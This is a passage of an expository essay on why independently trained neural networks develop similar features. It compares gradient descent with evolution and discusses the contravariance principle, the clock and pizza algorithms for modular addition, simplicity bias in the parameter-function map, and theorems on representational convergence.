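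The shared form of the equations is weak evidence that evolution and training build similar things. Frank describes his law as a way of partitioning change rather than an empirical hypothesis, and it fits Bayesian statistics and Newton's method just as well. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025), he writes that mostly "we do not know" how similar the circuits of organisms and machines are.

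### Where the match fails

Gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than a population of variants. Training therefore produces no variants that leave fewer descendants, and the biologists' test for selection has no literal counterpart. We can instead ask whether a network with a different feature would have a higher loss. If it would, task demand explains why trained networks lack that feature. If its loss would be just as low but training rarely reaches it, learning bias explains its absence. Researchers can sometimes build the alternative network by hand and measure its loss, which is much harder to do with a mammal's brain.

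Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, treat a network's random starting weights as a kind of population, with varied patterns from which gradient descent amplifies the useful ones. Olah similarly suspected that several neurons may start out detecting the same thing until one does it best and the others shift to different tasks. But these patterns and neurons do not reproduce, and Erden and Faltings point out that training has no mechanism for generating new variation on top of what it has already built.

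Gradient descent also directs its updates, by first calculating which small change to each weight would lower the loss. A mutation does not become more likely because it would help, and selection acts on mutations, good or bad, only after they occur. The average change can follow the same equation in both cases, but evolution needs new variation to replace what selection uses up, and gradient descent does not.

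K also changes during training, because the sensitivities depend on the current weights. In extremely wide networks it stays nearly constant, as *Neural Tangent Kernels for Complex Genetic Risk Prediction* (2025) notes. There, each weight barely moves, and the internal units respond much as they did before training. This cannot be true of networks that learn edge detectors, so their K must change while the features we want to explain are forming. What a network has already learned therefore affects what it can readily learn next, and late in training its biases partly reflect what the task required earlier.

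People choose network architectures and tend to keep the ones that work. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filter at every position in a picture. Its designers built in this repetition, whereas the repeated segments of animal bodies evolved. If convolution makes edge detectors easy to learn, learning bias explains why a particular network has them. But researchers may have kept convolution because it suits photographs, in which case the demands of the task also explain the bias.

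### Four possible causes of a shared feature

When two networks share a feature, there are four main possible causes. The task may require it, or the data may contain a regularity that networks learn regardless of the task. The architecture and training method may favour it over equally good alternatives. Or both networks may have inherited it from an earlier network's trained weights.

The statistics of the data need a separate place because they affect both g and K in the equation. They affect g because the loss measures performance on the data. They also affect K. In the network with two weights, A and B are coupled at 0.8 because the pictures overlap. If B were (0, 1), the same architecture would give a coupling of zero. So a strong coupling in K is not by itself evidence of learning bias.

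The table shows what each cause predicts if it is solely responsible and the experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Task demand | Data statistics | Learning bias | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, with the same inputs | Feature goes if the new task does not need it | Stays | Stays | Stays, at least early in retraining |
| Data, with the same kind of task | Stays if the task still needs it | Goes if the regularity is missing | Stays | Stays, at least early in retraining |
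| Architecture | Stays | Stays | May go | Goes, unless the trained weights can be transferred |
| Optimiser | Stays | Stays | May go | Stays |
| Seed | Stays | Stays | Usually stays | Stays if the runs start from the same trained weights |
| Starting weights, from inherited to random | Returns | Returns | Usually returns | Goes |

Under any of the four causes, a feature should usually reappear when the network is retrained from a different seed. Researchers often train the same network from several seeds to show that a feature is universal, but this mainly rules out an accident of one run. It cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the data or the architecture. Changing the architecture is more informative. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, the features matched almost as well as those of two Pythia models with different seeds. A bias specific to Transformers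 therefore cannot explain most of the match, though a bias shared by both architectures could still contribute.

Causes will often combine. If a task allows two solutions and the architecture favours one of them, the feature may disappear when either the task or the architecture changes. There is then no single answer to which one was responsible, just as the response to selection depends on both G and β. Experiments also rarely separate the causes as cleanly as the table does, because new photographs usually change what the task requires, and two architectures with different names may have much the same bias.

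### Opposite uses of "constraint"

Some authors use "constraint" for what others call selection. Kaznatcheev and Kording use it for cases where two parts of a model must match or the whole model fails. This is closer to the functional constraint that Montgomery and colleagues described in brains, which is a form of selection.

The difference matters most in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026). An "umwelt" is the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee's includes ultraviolet light and excludes red. The hypothesis is that systems develop similar representations to the extent that they develop under similar "ecological constraints". For an animal these include its surroundings, senses, goals and energy supply, and for a network its architecture, training data and objective. "Ecological constraints" therefore covers task demand, data statistics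 and learning bias together. Bosch and colleagues give the task a central role, but a reader who took "constraint" in its developmental sense would think they were playing it down.

Bosch and colleagues argue against the idea, which Huh and colleagues proposed for networks, that capable systems converge on one best representation of the world. They accept that some representations may be universal. Many animals may represent solid obstacles, for example, because echolocation, vision and touch can all reveal them. But they attribute such agreement to overlapping needs and circumstances, and expect most agreement to be partial. They also expect many differences to be useful specialisations rather than errors. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor and humans have three, and image networks typically rely more on texture than people do.

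They explain the strong resemblance among current networks by the narrow range of architectures and training data that researchers have tried. Human interests shape the photographs and object categories, and people often design the architectures with human vision in mind. This is a good objection to inferring a universal representation from such networks. It also weakens any experiment that swaps one popular architecture or photograph collection for another and finds no effect, because both may share the property that matters.

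Mahner and colleagues found that a vision model's unusual dimensions contribute about as much to its geometry as its shared ones, which is some evidence against treating differences as noise. However, Bosch and colleagues also count differences between networks with different random starting weights as systematic. Such networks can have the same architecture, data and objective, so different ecological constraints cannot explain why they differ.

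The hypothesis is also too broad to identify the cause of a shared feature. It is consistent with a feature that disappears when the data change and with one that disappears when the architecture changes. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on much more varied data, such as smells or echoes, and with less familiar architectures and objectives, to find out when the resemblance disappears. Researchers would have to change the data, architecture and objective one at a time to learn which is responsible.

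## Does a hard task leave only one good solution?

A hard task rules out most networks, but often several remain that perform it equally well. Researchers disagree about whether to count these as different solutions, partly because they compare networks at different levels of detail. Two networks can follow the same general method but use different calculations, and networks with very similar internal activity can have quite different weights.

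### Three arguments for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to expect capable networks to represent the world alike. One is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. This is mainly an argument from task demand, although the paper also counts each training example as a further requirement, so the statistics of the data matter too. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports the argument with a theorem in which the variety of the tasks matters most. Networks can converge if their tasks together cover all the ways the underlying data vary.

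Another argument is that capacity explains why larger networks agree more. If one representation is best, small networks may lack the capacity to form it and may settle on different approximations, while large networks can form it. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists, so it cannot be evidence for one.

Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, so extra capacity might instead make them less alike. Huh and colleagues reply that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. Only this argument is plainly about learning bias. On this account, the task allows more than one solution, and networks tend to reach similar ones because of that bias.

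Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more of a varied set of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another. This fits the argument from many tasks, but the more capable models may also have been larger or trained on more data, so the comparison cannot be used to distinguish between the three arguments.

### The contravariance principle

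The argument from many tasks is a version of the contravariance principle, the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it. Many different networks could tell two plain shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed the principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* as a reason to compare trained networks with brains.

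Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second. The harder task therefore cannot have more solutions, a principle they describe as a tautology.

A harder task can have fewer solutions without those solutions being more alike. Suppose that the solutions to an easy task are the numbers 1 to 10, and that only 1 and 10 also solve a harder task. The average difference between two solutions rises from 3.7 to 9. It would therefore take experiments or a stronger theory to show whether hard tasks leave similar solutions. Cao and Yamins think object recognition is probably hard enough to force a good deal of similarity, though they do not claim that any task has a unique solution.

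They also point out that a brain structure shared by many species might have been one of several workable solutions. Evolution may have reached only that one, and history or development may then have kept later species close to it. In that case, they would expect a network trained on the same task to resemble the brain only if all the workable solutions were similar.

### A formal version

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems about two networks that do the same task. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's totals in that layer into the other's for every input. They call them strongly aligned if each unit in one network matches a single unit in the other, apart from scale.

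Individual units matter even for weak alignment, which seems to require much less because a linear map can mix the units in any proportions. They matter because a network usually replaces negative totals with zero before passing them on. Suppose network A has two units with totals z₁ and z₂, and network B has two with totals z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The two layers are weakly aligned. The table shows what each layer passes on as z₁ rises and z₂ stays at 5.

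| z₁ | Network A passes on | Network B passes on |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 5) | (4, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 5) | (6, 0) |

B's activations change in equal steps, while A's stay the same and then change. A linear map turns equal steps into equal steps, so it cannot turn B's activations into A's. If the next layers use these activations, those layers will usually not be weakly aligned. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after such a nonlinearity, their units must bend at the same places, so the units match.

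This reasoning applies only to "used" units. A unit is used if its total is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives it a weight other than zero. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can do the task well enough. If the two networks are exactly weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then

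share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m ÷ d

In a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 90 per cent match if the task needs 90 of them, but only 10 per cent if it needs 10. More may match in the second case if the network uses more units than it needs. A hard task here is therefore one that needs most of the units in a layer, which differs from what Cao and Yamins meant by "hard".

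Because strong alignment ignores the scale of each unit, two strongly aligned networks can still disagree about which pictures are nearest neighbours.

### Agreement that spreads backwards

The theorem about m and d assumes that two layers already agree, so it cannot explain why they do. A second theorem assumes agreement only in the last layer. Each output is a weighted sum of bent curves, one for each unit in the previous layer. If neither network has redundant units, two sums that are equal for every input must, with rare exceptions, consist of the same curves. The units in the previous layer therefore match, and the same reasoning then applies to the layer before that. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

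Real networks agree only approximately, and the guarantee weakens as the argument moves back through the layers. If e is the error in the match at the last layer, L is the most by which the error can grow at each step back, and θ is how accurately two units must match, then

share of units that match ≥ 1 − (e × L × L × …)² ÷ ((1 − θ)² × d)

with one L for each step. Suppose that each layer has 100 units, the required accuracy is 0.9, the error is 0.1 and L is 2. The guaranteed share is 96 per cent one layer back, 84 per cent two layers back and 36 per cent three layers back. Four layers back, there is no guarantee at all. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate the values of L for real networks, so we cannot yet tell how far the guarantee would reach in a deep one.

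Networks that differ only in their random seed show a related pattern. In image networks similar to AlexNet, an influential early design, two networks are nearly linearly related at each layer before the step that sets negative totals to zero, much less so after it, and nearly so again at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop after this step as evidence that the units are used. But if every unit in one network exactly matched a unit in the other, apart from a positive scale factor, the networks would still be linearly related after the step. The drop therefore also suggests that many units have no such match.

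### Are large networks minimal enough?

The zippering theorem requires each layer to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates the work of others. Large networks often seem to have far more weights than they need, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that m should be compared with the width of a layer rather than the number of weights. One common vision model has layers of 768 and 3,072 units, which is not obviously too many for representing everything in photographs. They also note that language models keep getting better at predicting text as they get larger, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful.

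This is weak evidence about m, because a network twice as wide might predict slightly better even if many of its new units repeat what others do. Yamins and Nayebi accept that researchers would have to measure m, for example by narrowing a layer and retraining the network.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers controlled how much width a task needed by training "student" networks of different widths to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. Once a student was as wide as the teacher, it had enough width for the task, and any extra added redundancy. Standard methods of removing unnecessary weights underestimated this redundancy. Whether a network is minimal therefore depends on its size relative to the task, and nobody knows the equivalent of the teacher's width for photographs or text.

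The theorem also allows exceptions, which would almost never occur with randomly chosen weights, but training does not choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, though they leave the question open. Even their argument from task demand therefore depends partly on learning bias.

Minimal solutions need not be unique either, and a proof that there is only one depends on which kinds of solution we allow. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied transducers, systems with hidden states that receive inputs and produce outputs. If the current state, input and output always determine the next state, there is a single minimal transducer for any behaviour. Without that restriction, some simple behaviours have implementations with very different structures.

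### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is a useful test because researchers can work out almost exactly how a small network does it. The task is to add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number, and keep the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small Transformer had learned to do this by turning numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, each number is worth 30 degrees, so 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and adding two angles in this form requires multiplication:

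cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β

Attention, the part of a Transformer that retrieves information from other positions, can do the multiplying.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm and found another, which they called the pizza algorithm. It also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The table shows where that point falls on a 12-hour clock.

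| Sum | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60° and 240° | none | 0 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | none | 0 |

The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the midpoint, without multiplying the two inputs. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoints all fall at the centre. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

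Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of Transformer on addition modulo 59. The kind with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. The other kind had attention fixed at the same value for every position, so it could not multiply the inputs as the clock algorithm does, and it learned the pizza algorithm.

The two algorithms produce different output scores. In the pizza algorithm, the score of the right answer falls as the midpoint gets closer to the centre, so it depends on the difference between the two inputs, unlike in the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. With only three circles left, this network got 91.4 per cent of sums right, compared with 100 per cent for the clock network.

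As network width and attention strength varied, the trained networks switched sharply between the clock and pizza algorithms. Some networks used several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used methods without circles. The task and the training examples stayed the same, so neither can explain why one network learned the clock and another the pizza. This is good evidence that the difference came from learning bias.

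### One algorithm beneath them?

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the clock was one case of a more general method. Modular addition is a mathematical group, a set of operations that combine according to fixed rules. The ways to reorder a pack of cards also form a group. They suggested that networks represent each operation as a matrix and combine two operations by multiplying their matrices. But when Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under the same conditions to combine reorderings, they found circuits based on cosets instead. A coset is a family of related operations, such as all the reorderings that put the same card on top.

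McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the disagreement is largely about detail. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us reconstruct a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, which is true of 10, 23, 36 and so on, it must be 10, the only number in both lists.

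The networks use a less exact version. Each unit's activity rises and falls in a wave as the input runs through all the numbers, and the number of cycles is the unit's frequency. Modulo 59, the wave of a unit with frequency 17 rises and falls only once if we order the numbers in steps of seven: 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. The unit is active for a run of neighbours in this order, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Its activity gives a rough clue to the answer, and units with other frequencies give different clues.

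A few frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Suppose an answer k places from the right one scores cos(2πfk ÷ 59) for each frequency f, and these scores are added. With a frequency of 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could change the result. With frequencies of 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong one about 1.94. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the number we divide by. The clock, pizza and simpler networks they trained followed this pattern.

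The account by McCracken and colleagues is general but testable. It would be wrong if the units did not respond in waves, or if the number of frequencies in these networks grew much faster than predicted. It fits the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found, but its extension to all groups is a conjecture. Architecture also affects the solution. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the input numbers use every available frequency, which is 29 when the modulus is 59. Adding either another layer or a learned representation greatly reduces the number of frequencies.

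Whether clock and pizza networks have learned the same solution therefore depends on what has to match.

| What has to match | Standard used by | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract algorithm | McCracken and colleagues | Same |
| The steps of the calculation | Zhong and colleagues | Different |
| Which inputs are neighbours | Huh and colleagues | Depends on the frequencies |
| The units, apart from scale | Yamins and Nayebi | Different |

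Modular addition also shows that two networks can do the same task without meeting the conditions of the zippering theorem. A network with frequencies of 3, 17 and 44 and another with 5, 8 and 21 can both get every sum right. But no linear map turns one network's output scores into the other's, because scaling and adding waves of some frequencies cannot produce a wave of a different frequency. The networks are therefore not weakly aligned at the last layer, so the theorem does not apply to them.

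### Variety among recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, updating an internal state as it goes. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to the same task, though these fell into only a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) also found that networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several internal structures, but the group of units behind one of the rhythms stayed relatively independent in most runs.

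Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether harder tasks reduce this variety. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering the last signal on each of several channels or comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. For each version of a task they trained 50 networks from different seeds and compared them in three ways:

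- **Behaviour:** how much their errors varied on longer trials than those in training.
- **Dynamics:** how similarly their internal states changed from one step to the next.
- **Weights:** how far apart their weights were after the best possible reordering of the units.

The networks became more alike in their dynamics and behaviour on harder tasks, as the contravariance principle would suggest, but less alike in their weights. Even where the dynamics were most similar, they were not identical. On average, two networks differed about ten times as much as two samples of activity from the same network.

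Yamins and Nayebi think their theory predicts this result, because networks can carry out the same computation with their units reordered or rescaled, or with redundant units. Reordering cannot explain the result, because Huang and colleagues had already allowed for it. Rescaling is also a poor explanation, because these networks used a smooth S-shaped response that changes form when its input is rescaled. Redundancy remains possible, although a harder task should leave fewer spare units in a network of the same size. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that harder tasks moved the weights further from their random starting values, which could increase the distance between networks even if their structure were no more varied.

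Larger networks were more alike in all three respects. This supports the capacity argument of Huh and colleagues and counts against the advice of Cao and Yamins to use networks just large enough for the task. But the researchers had adjusted the training so that networks of every size changed their internal features by similar amounts. Without that adjustment, greater width can make the dynamics more varied. When they compared the representations at each moment, ignoring how the states changed over time, they found no consistent trend with task difficulty or network size.

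### Solutions that training usually misses

When many networks reach the same solution, the task may have only one good solution, or training may have failed to find the others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tested this by training networks one after another and penalising each new one if its activity could be predicted from that of earlier networks. Recurrent networks usually hold information in a stable or slowly changing state. The later networks did the same tasks using activity that changed continually, and they sometimes did better in difficult conditions outside their training. The usual solution was therefore not the only one, and it was not always the best. A bias in learning is a more likely reason that networks normally share it than the demands of the task.

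A much smaller example shows how the task and the preference can interact. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes a network that must sort four points into two classes. Each point has three coordinates. The first two determine the class only in combination, while the third determines it alone, with a gap of size Δ between the classes. The network can solve the task either by reading the third coordinate with two units or by using four units, one for each point. Networks learn to read the third coordinate when the gap is large and to use one unit per point when it is small.

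The original explanation was that networks adopt whichever method they learn faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that a bias toward low energy use, meaning small weights and little activity, would give the same result. Under either explanation, the task allows both solutions, and a bias favors one or the other depending on the data.

All these tasks are small, and Cao and Yamins would expect small tasks to have several solutions. The results are good evidence that networks can agree for reasons other than the demands of the task, but weaker evidence about networks that learn from photographs or large collections of text. Researchers could adapt the penalty that produced the unusual recurrent networks to train image networks to avoid the features of earlier ones, then test whether they recognise objects equally well without edge detectors.

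## Do architecture and training method favour certain features?

Architecture and training method favour some solutions over others that would work equally well. Experiments give good evidence of this for the overall function a network computes, and it has been proved for the internal representations of very simple networks. It is harder to establish for a particular feature of a realistic network, as a dispute about networks trained to navigate shows.

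### The arrival of the frequent

In biology, mutation produces some variants more often than others, and this bias can sometimes outweigh selection. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied this with computer models of RNA, a molecule made of a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, which folds back on itself. The sequence of letters is the genotype, and the folded shape is the phenotype. Chains of 20 letters have about 1.1 trillion possible sequences but only 11,219 shapes, and most sequences fold into a small fraction of those shapes. A random mutation is therefore much more likely to produce a common shape than a rare one.

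Let φ be the chance that a mutation produces a particular new shape, and let M be the number of new mutations in the whole population in each generation. Then, roughly,

average wait for the shape = 1 ÷ (M × φ) generations

Suppose there is one new mutation per generation. A shape that 1 mutation in 100 produces takes 100 generations to appear on average, and one that 1 in 100 million produces takes 100 million. If the environment changes after a million generations, the rare shape has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing by then, however useful it would have been.

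Schaper and Louis simulated populations of 1,000 individuals with 12-letter chains that could evolve either of two fitter shapes. About 6.7 per cent of mutations produced one shape and 0.15 per cent the other, a 45-fold difference. The more common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rarer one was much fitter. No single mutation led from one to the other, so a population dominated by the more common shape could not easily switch to the rarer one.

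A new mutant's chance of spreading through a large population is roughly twice its fitness advantage, if that advantage is small. The rate at which a shape takes over is then proportional to φ times its advantage, so the rarer shape would need about 45 times the more common shape's advantage to be equally likely to take over. As in the breeder's equation, the outcome depends on both the supply of variation and the strength of selection.

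The differences are far greater for longer chains. In simulations of chains of 20 letters, the most common shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42 per cent of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced had still not appeared.

The same bias may operate in nature. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review a study in which randomly chosen sequences accurately predicted the properties of natural RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. They point out that common shapes may be good enough for selection not to favour unusual ones, because small differences in shape may not matter much for function.

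In simulations from 2022, populations could usually still reach the fittest shape, even though the researchers had assigned fitness to the shapes at random. In a model of computer-drawn figures called Biomorphs, suitable routes to the fittest form existed, but very few populations followed them. A biased supply of variants can therefore keep the fittest form from evolving, though it does not always do so.

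### Choosing weights at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) applied the same idea to neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They treated a network's weights like a genotype and the function it computes like a phenotype. The parameter-function map assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Many settings give the same function, and some functions may come from far more settings than others.

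They tested this on a small network with seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1. A function assigns an output to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. They chose its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1 ÷ (89 × r), so the most common function appears about once in 89 tries and the thousandth about once in 89,000. If every function had been equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice.

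The common functions were all simple. This agrees with a general bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. K(f) is the complexity of f, which is strictly the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No method can calculate this in general, so the researchers estimated it from how well a standard method could compress the function's list of answers. A list of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, while an irregular list hardly compresses. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, and 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

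The bound is only an upper limit. It requires complex functions to be rare, but simple ones could be rare too, so it does not prove that networks are biased. The evidence for the bias comes from the sampling. A larger network that assigned labels to 1,000 photographs showed a similar pattern.

### How strong must the bias be?

Nobody had changed the strength of the bias to see what happened until Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. The strength matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If the probability of each function is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias, the total probability of all functions with complexity K is roughly proportional to 2^((1−α)K).

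| Complexity K | Number of functions | Relative total probability, α = 1 | Relative total probability, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10⁶ | 1 | 16 |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 1 | 4,096 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 1 | 1,048,576 |

When α is 1, the bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions, so a random network is as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. When α is 0.8, any given simple function is still much more likely than any given complex one, but there are so many complex functions that a random network will nearly always compute one of them.

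Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions by changing the spread of the random starting weights. A wider spread weakens the bias in networks whose units have a smooth S-shaped response. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly. Networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors on the test inputs when the correct function was simple, but both kinds of network did badly when it was very complex.

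Networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits or small photographs also did worse when their starting weights had a wider spread. The task and the data stayed the same in these comparisons, so the results are good evidence that learning bias affects which function a network finds, among the many that fit the data.

### From functions to features

The number of weight settings that produce a function may affect how likely training is to find it, even though gradient descent does not rely on random mutations. The proposed reason is that a function with more settings occupies a larger region of the space of possible weights, and a training run that starts at a random point is more likely to end up in a large region.

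*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), also from Louis's group, tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a few training examples instead of the whole set. For several standard networks and datasets, the researchers compared how often SGD found each function with how often random weights that fit the training examples would produce it. The two probabilities agreed closely. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias, which would mean the bias comes mostly from the architecture and the starting weights.

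It is unclear how much of the behaviour of large trained networks this explains. Valle Pérez and colleagues said the similarity between SGD and random sampling needed much more study. In their small test, ordinary SGD failed to fit all the training examples, so they had to use variants. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain why large networks generalise at all, but not why some generalise better than others. They expect SGD to add useful biases of its own, partly by letting networks learn features, and think these biases probably account for much of the progress of models such as GPT-4.

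A more basic difficulty is that the theory is about functions, and two networks can compute the same function with different internal features. Mingard and colleagues found that their small networks behaved much like a theoretical network of infinite width. In the standard theory, the internal units of such a network barely change during training, so a network can be biased towards simple functions without learning any edge detectors.

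The preference for simple functions may therefore explain why separately trained networks give similar answers to new inputs. Explaining why they also have similar features would require a further bias towards some of the networks that compute the same function over others.

### One function, many representations

Researchers can analyse this further bias exactly in linear networks, where each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. A single layer could compute the same function as a linear network with many layers, but the multilayer network still has internal representations, and training determines which of the possible ones it learns.

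Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for every optimal solution of a linear network with two layers of weights. The second layer can undo almost any change to the first, so the internal representation is nearly arbitrary. In one such network, which linked items to their positions in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' internal representations in the shape of an elephant without changing any of the outputs. In a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits, they arranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

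They then looked for requirements that would rule out such arbitrary representations. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights ruled them out, but requiring it to do well on new data or to tolerate noisy inputs did not.

A network with two weights shows why. Suppose its output is w₂ × w₁ × x and the correct output is 4x. Any two weights whose product is 4 solve the task perfectly. If we add independent random errors of variance s² to both weights, the expected squared error for x = 1 is s² × (w₁² + w₂²), plus a term that is the same for every solution.

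| w₁ | w₂ | Hidden activation for x = 1 | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 64.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The balanced solution is the most robust to weight noise. In a larger linear network, requiring maximum robustness completely determines how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer, although the whole pattern can still be rotated or reflected. Two networks that learn the same data and are as robust as possible must therefore have the same internal geometry.

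Braun and colleagues also tested the nonlinear digit networks. They added duplicate or useless units, or rescaled existing ones, without changing the outputs. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals.

Selection could have produced this kind of robustness in brains. The strengths of connections between neurons fluctuate, so an animal whose circuits tolerate this may behave more reliably and leave more descendants. But a trained network's weights normally stay fixed during use, so tolerating changes to them does not reduce its loss. Any tendency of training to favour robust solutions would therefore be a learning bias.

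### A side effect of stochastic gradient descent

Training may well favour them, according to a theorem about deep linear networks. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, start from an approximation in which SGD behaves as if it were minimising

loss + η × average of (size of the gradient for one example)²

where η is the learning rate. Among solutions with equally low loss, SGD should therefore prefer those for which single examples have the smallest gradients. These gradients do not vanish even at the best solution, because the correct answers in the training data contain some random error.

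If the two-weight network's answer for an input x is wrong by e, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to e × w₂ × x, and the gradient for w₂ to e × w₁ × x. The sum of their squares is proportional to w₁² + w₂², the quantity in the table. So the side effect of SGD favours the solution that is most robust to noise in the weights.

Ziyin and Chuang proved that if two deep linear networks both minimise this combined quantity, every layer in one has the same geometry as every layer in the other, apart from overall scale. The networks can have different depths, widths and starting weights, and their inputs can be different linear transformations of the same data. Almost none of the other solutions that minimise the loss match in this way, so the task does not require the match. The simplicity of the function cannot explain it either, because all these solutions compute the same function.

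The theorem does not prove that SGD always reaches this minimum, although experiments with deep linear networks agree with the theorem. The match can also fail if one network's inputs contain relevant information that the other's lack, or if the correct answers are transformed differently for the two networks. It can also fail if training stalls at a poor solution or takes steps too large to settle at the matching one.

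A penalty on large weights also breaks the match. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, such a penalty made linear autoencoders match, but those networks received the same kind of input. Suppose a network must output 4x₁ and x₂, the two inputs vary equally, and the errors in the answers are equally large. A second network does the same task but receives 2x₁ instead of x₁. The table shows how far each network's hidden layer spreads the data along x₁, compared with x₂.

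| What selects the solution | Original inputs | First input doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Small single-example gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Small weights | 2 | 2.83 |

Each preference leads to one particular geometry, so either can give networks the same geometry if their inputs are the same. Only the preference for small gradients gives the same geometry when the inputs are rescaled. This matters when comparing text and image networks, whose inputs are very different.

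These networks are a poor model of how features develop in real networks. In Ziyin and Chuang's solution, the middle layers do little except rotate the representation, which is why every layer matches every other. In an image network, later layers build curves and objects from the edges that earlier layers detect. Ziyin and Chuang also note that CKA scores for real text and image networks are around 0.2, far below the perfect score of 1 in their theorem. Their result is good evidence that a training method can create agreement that the task does not require, but it does not estimate how much agreement the method creates in practice.

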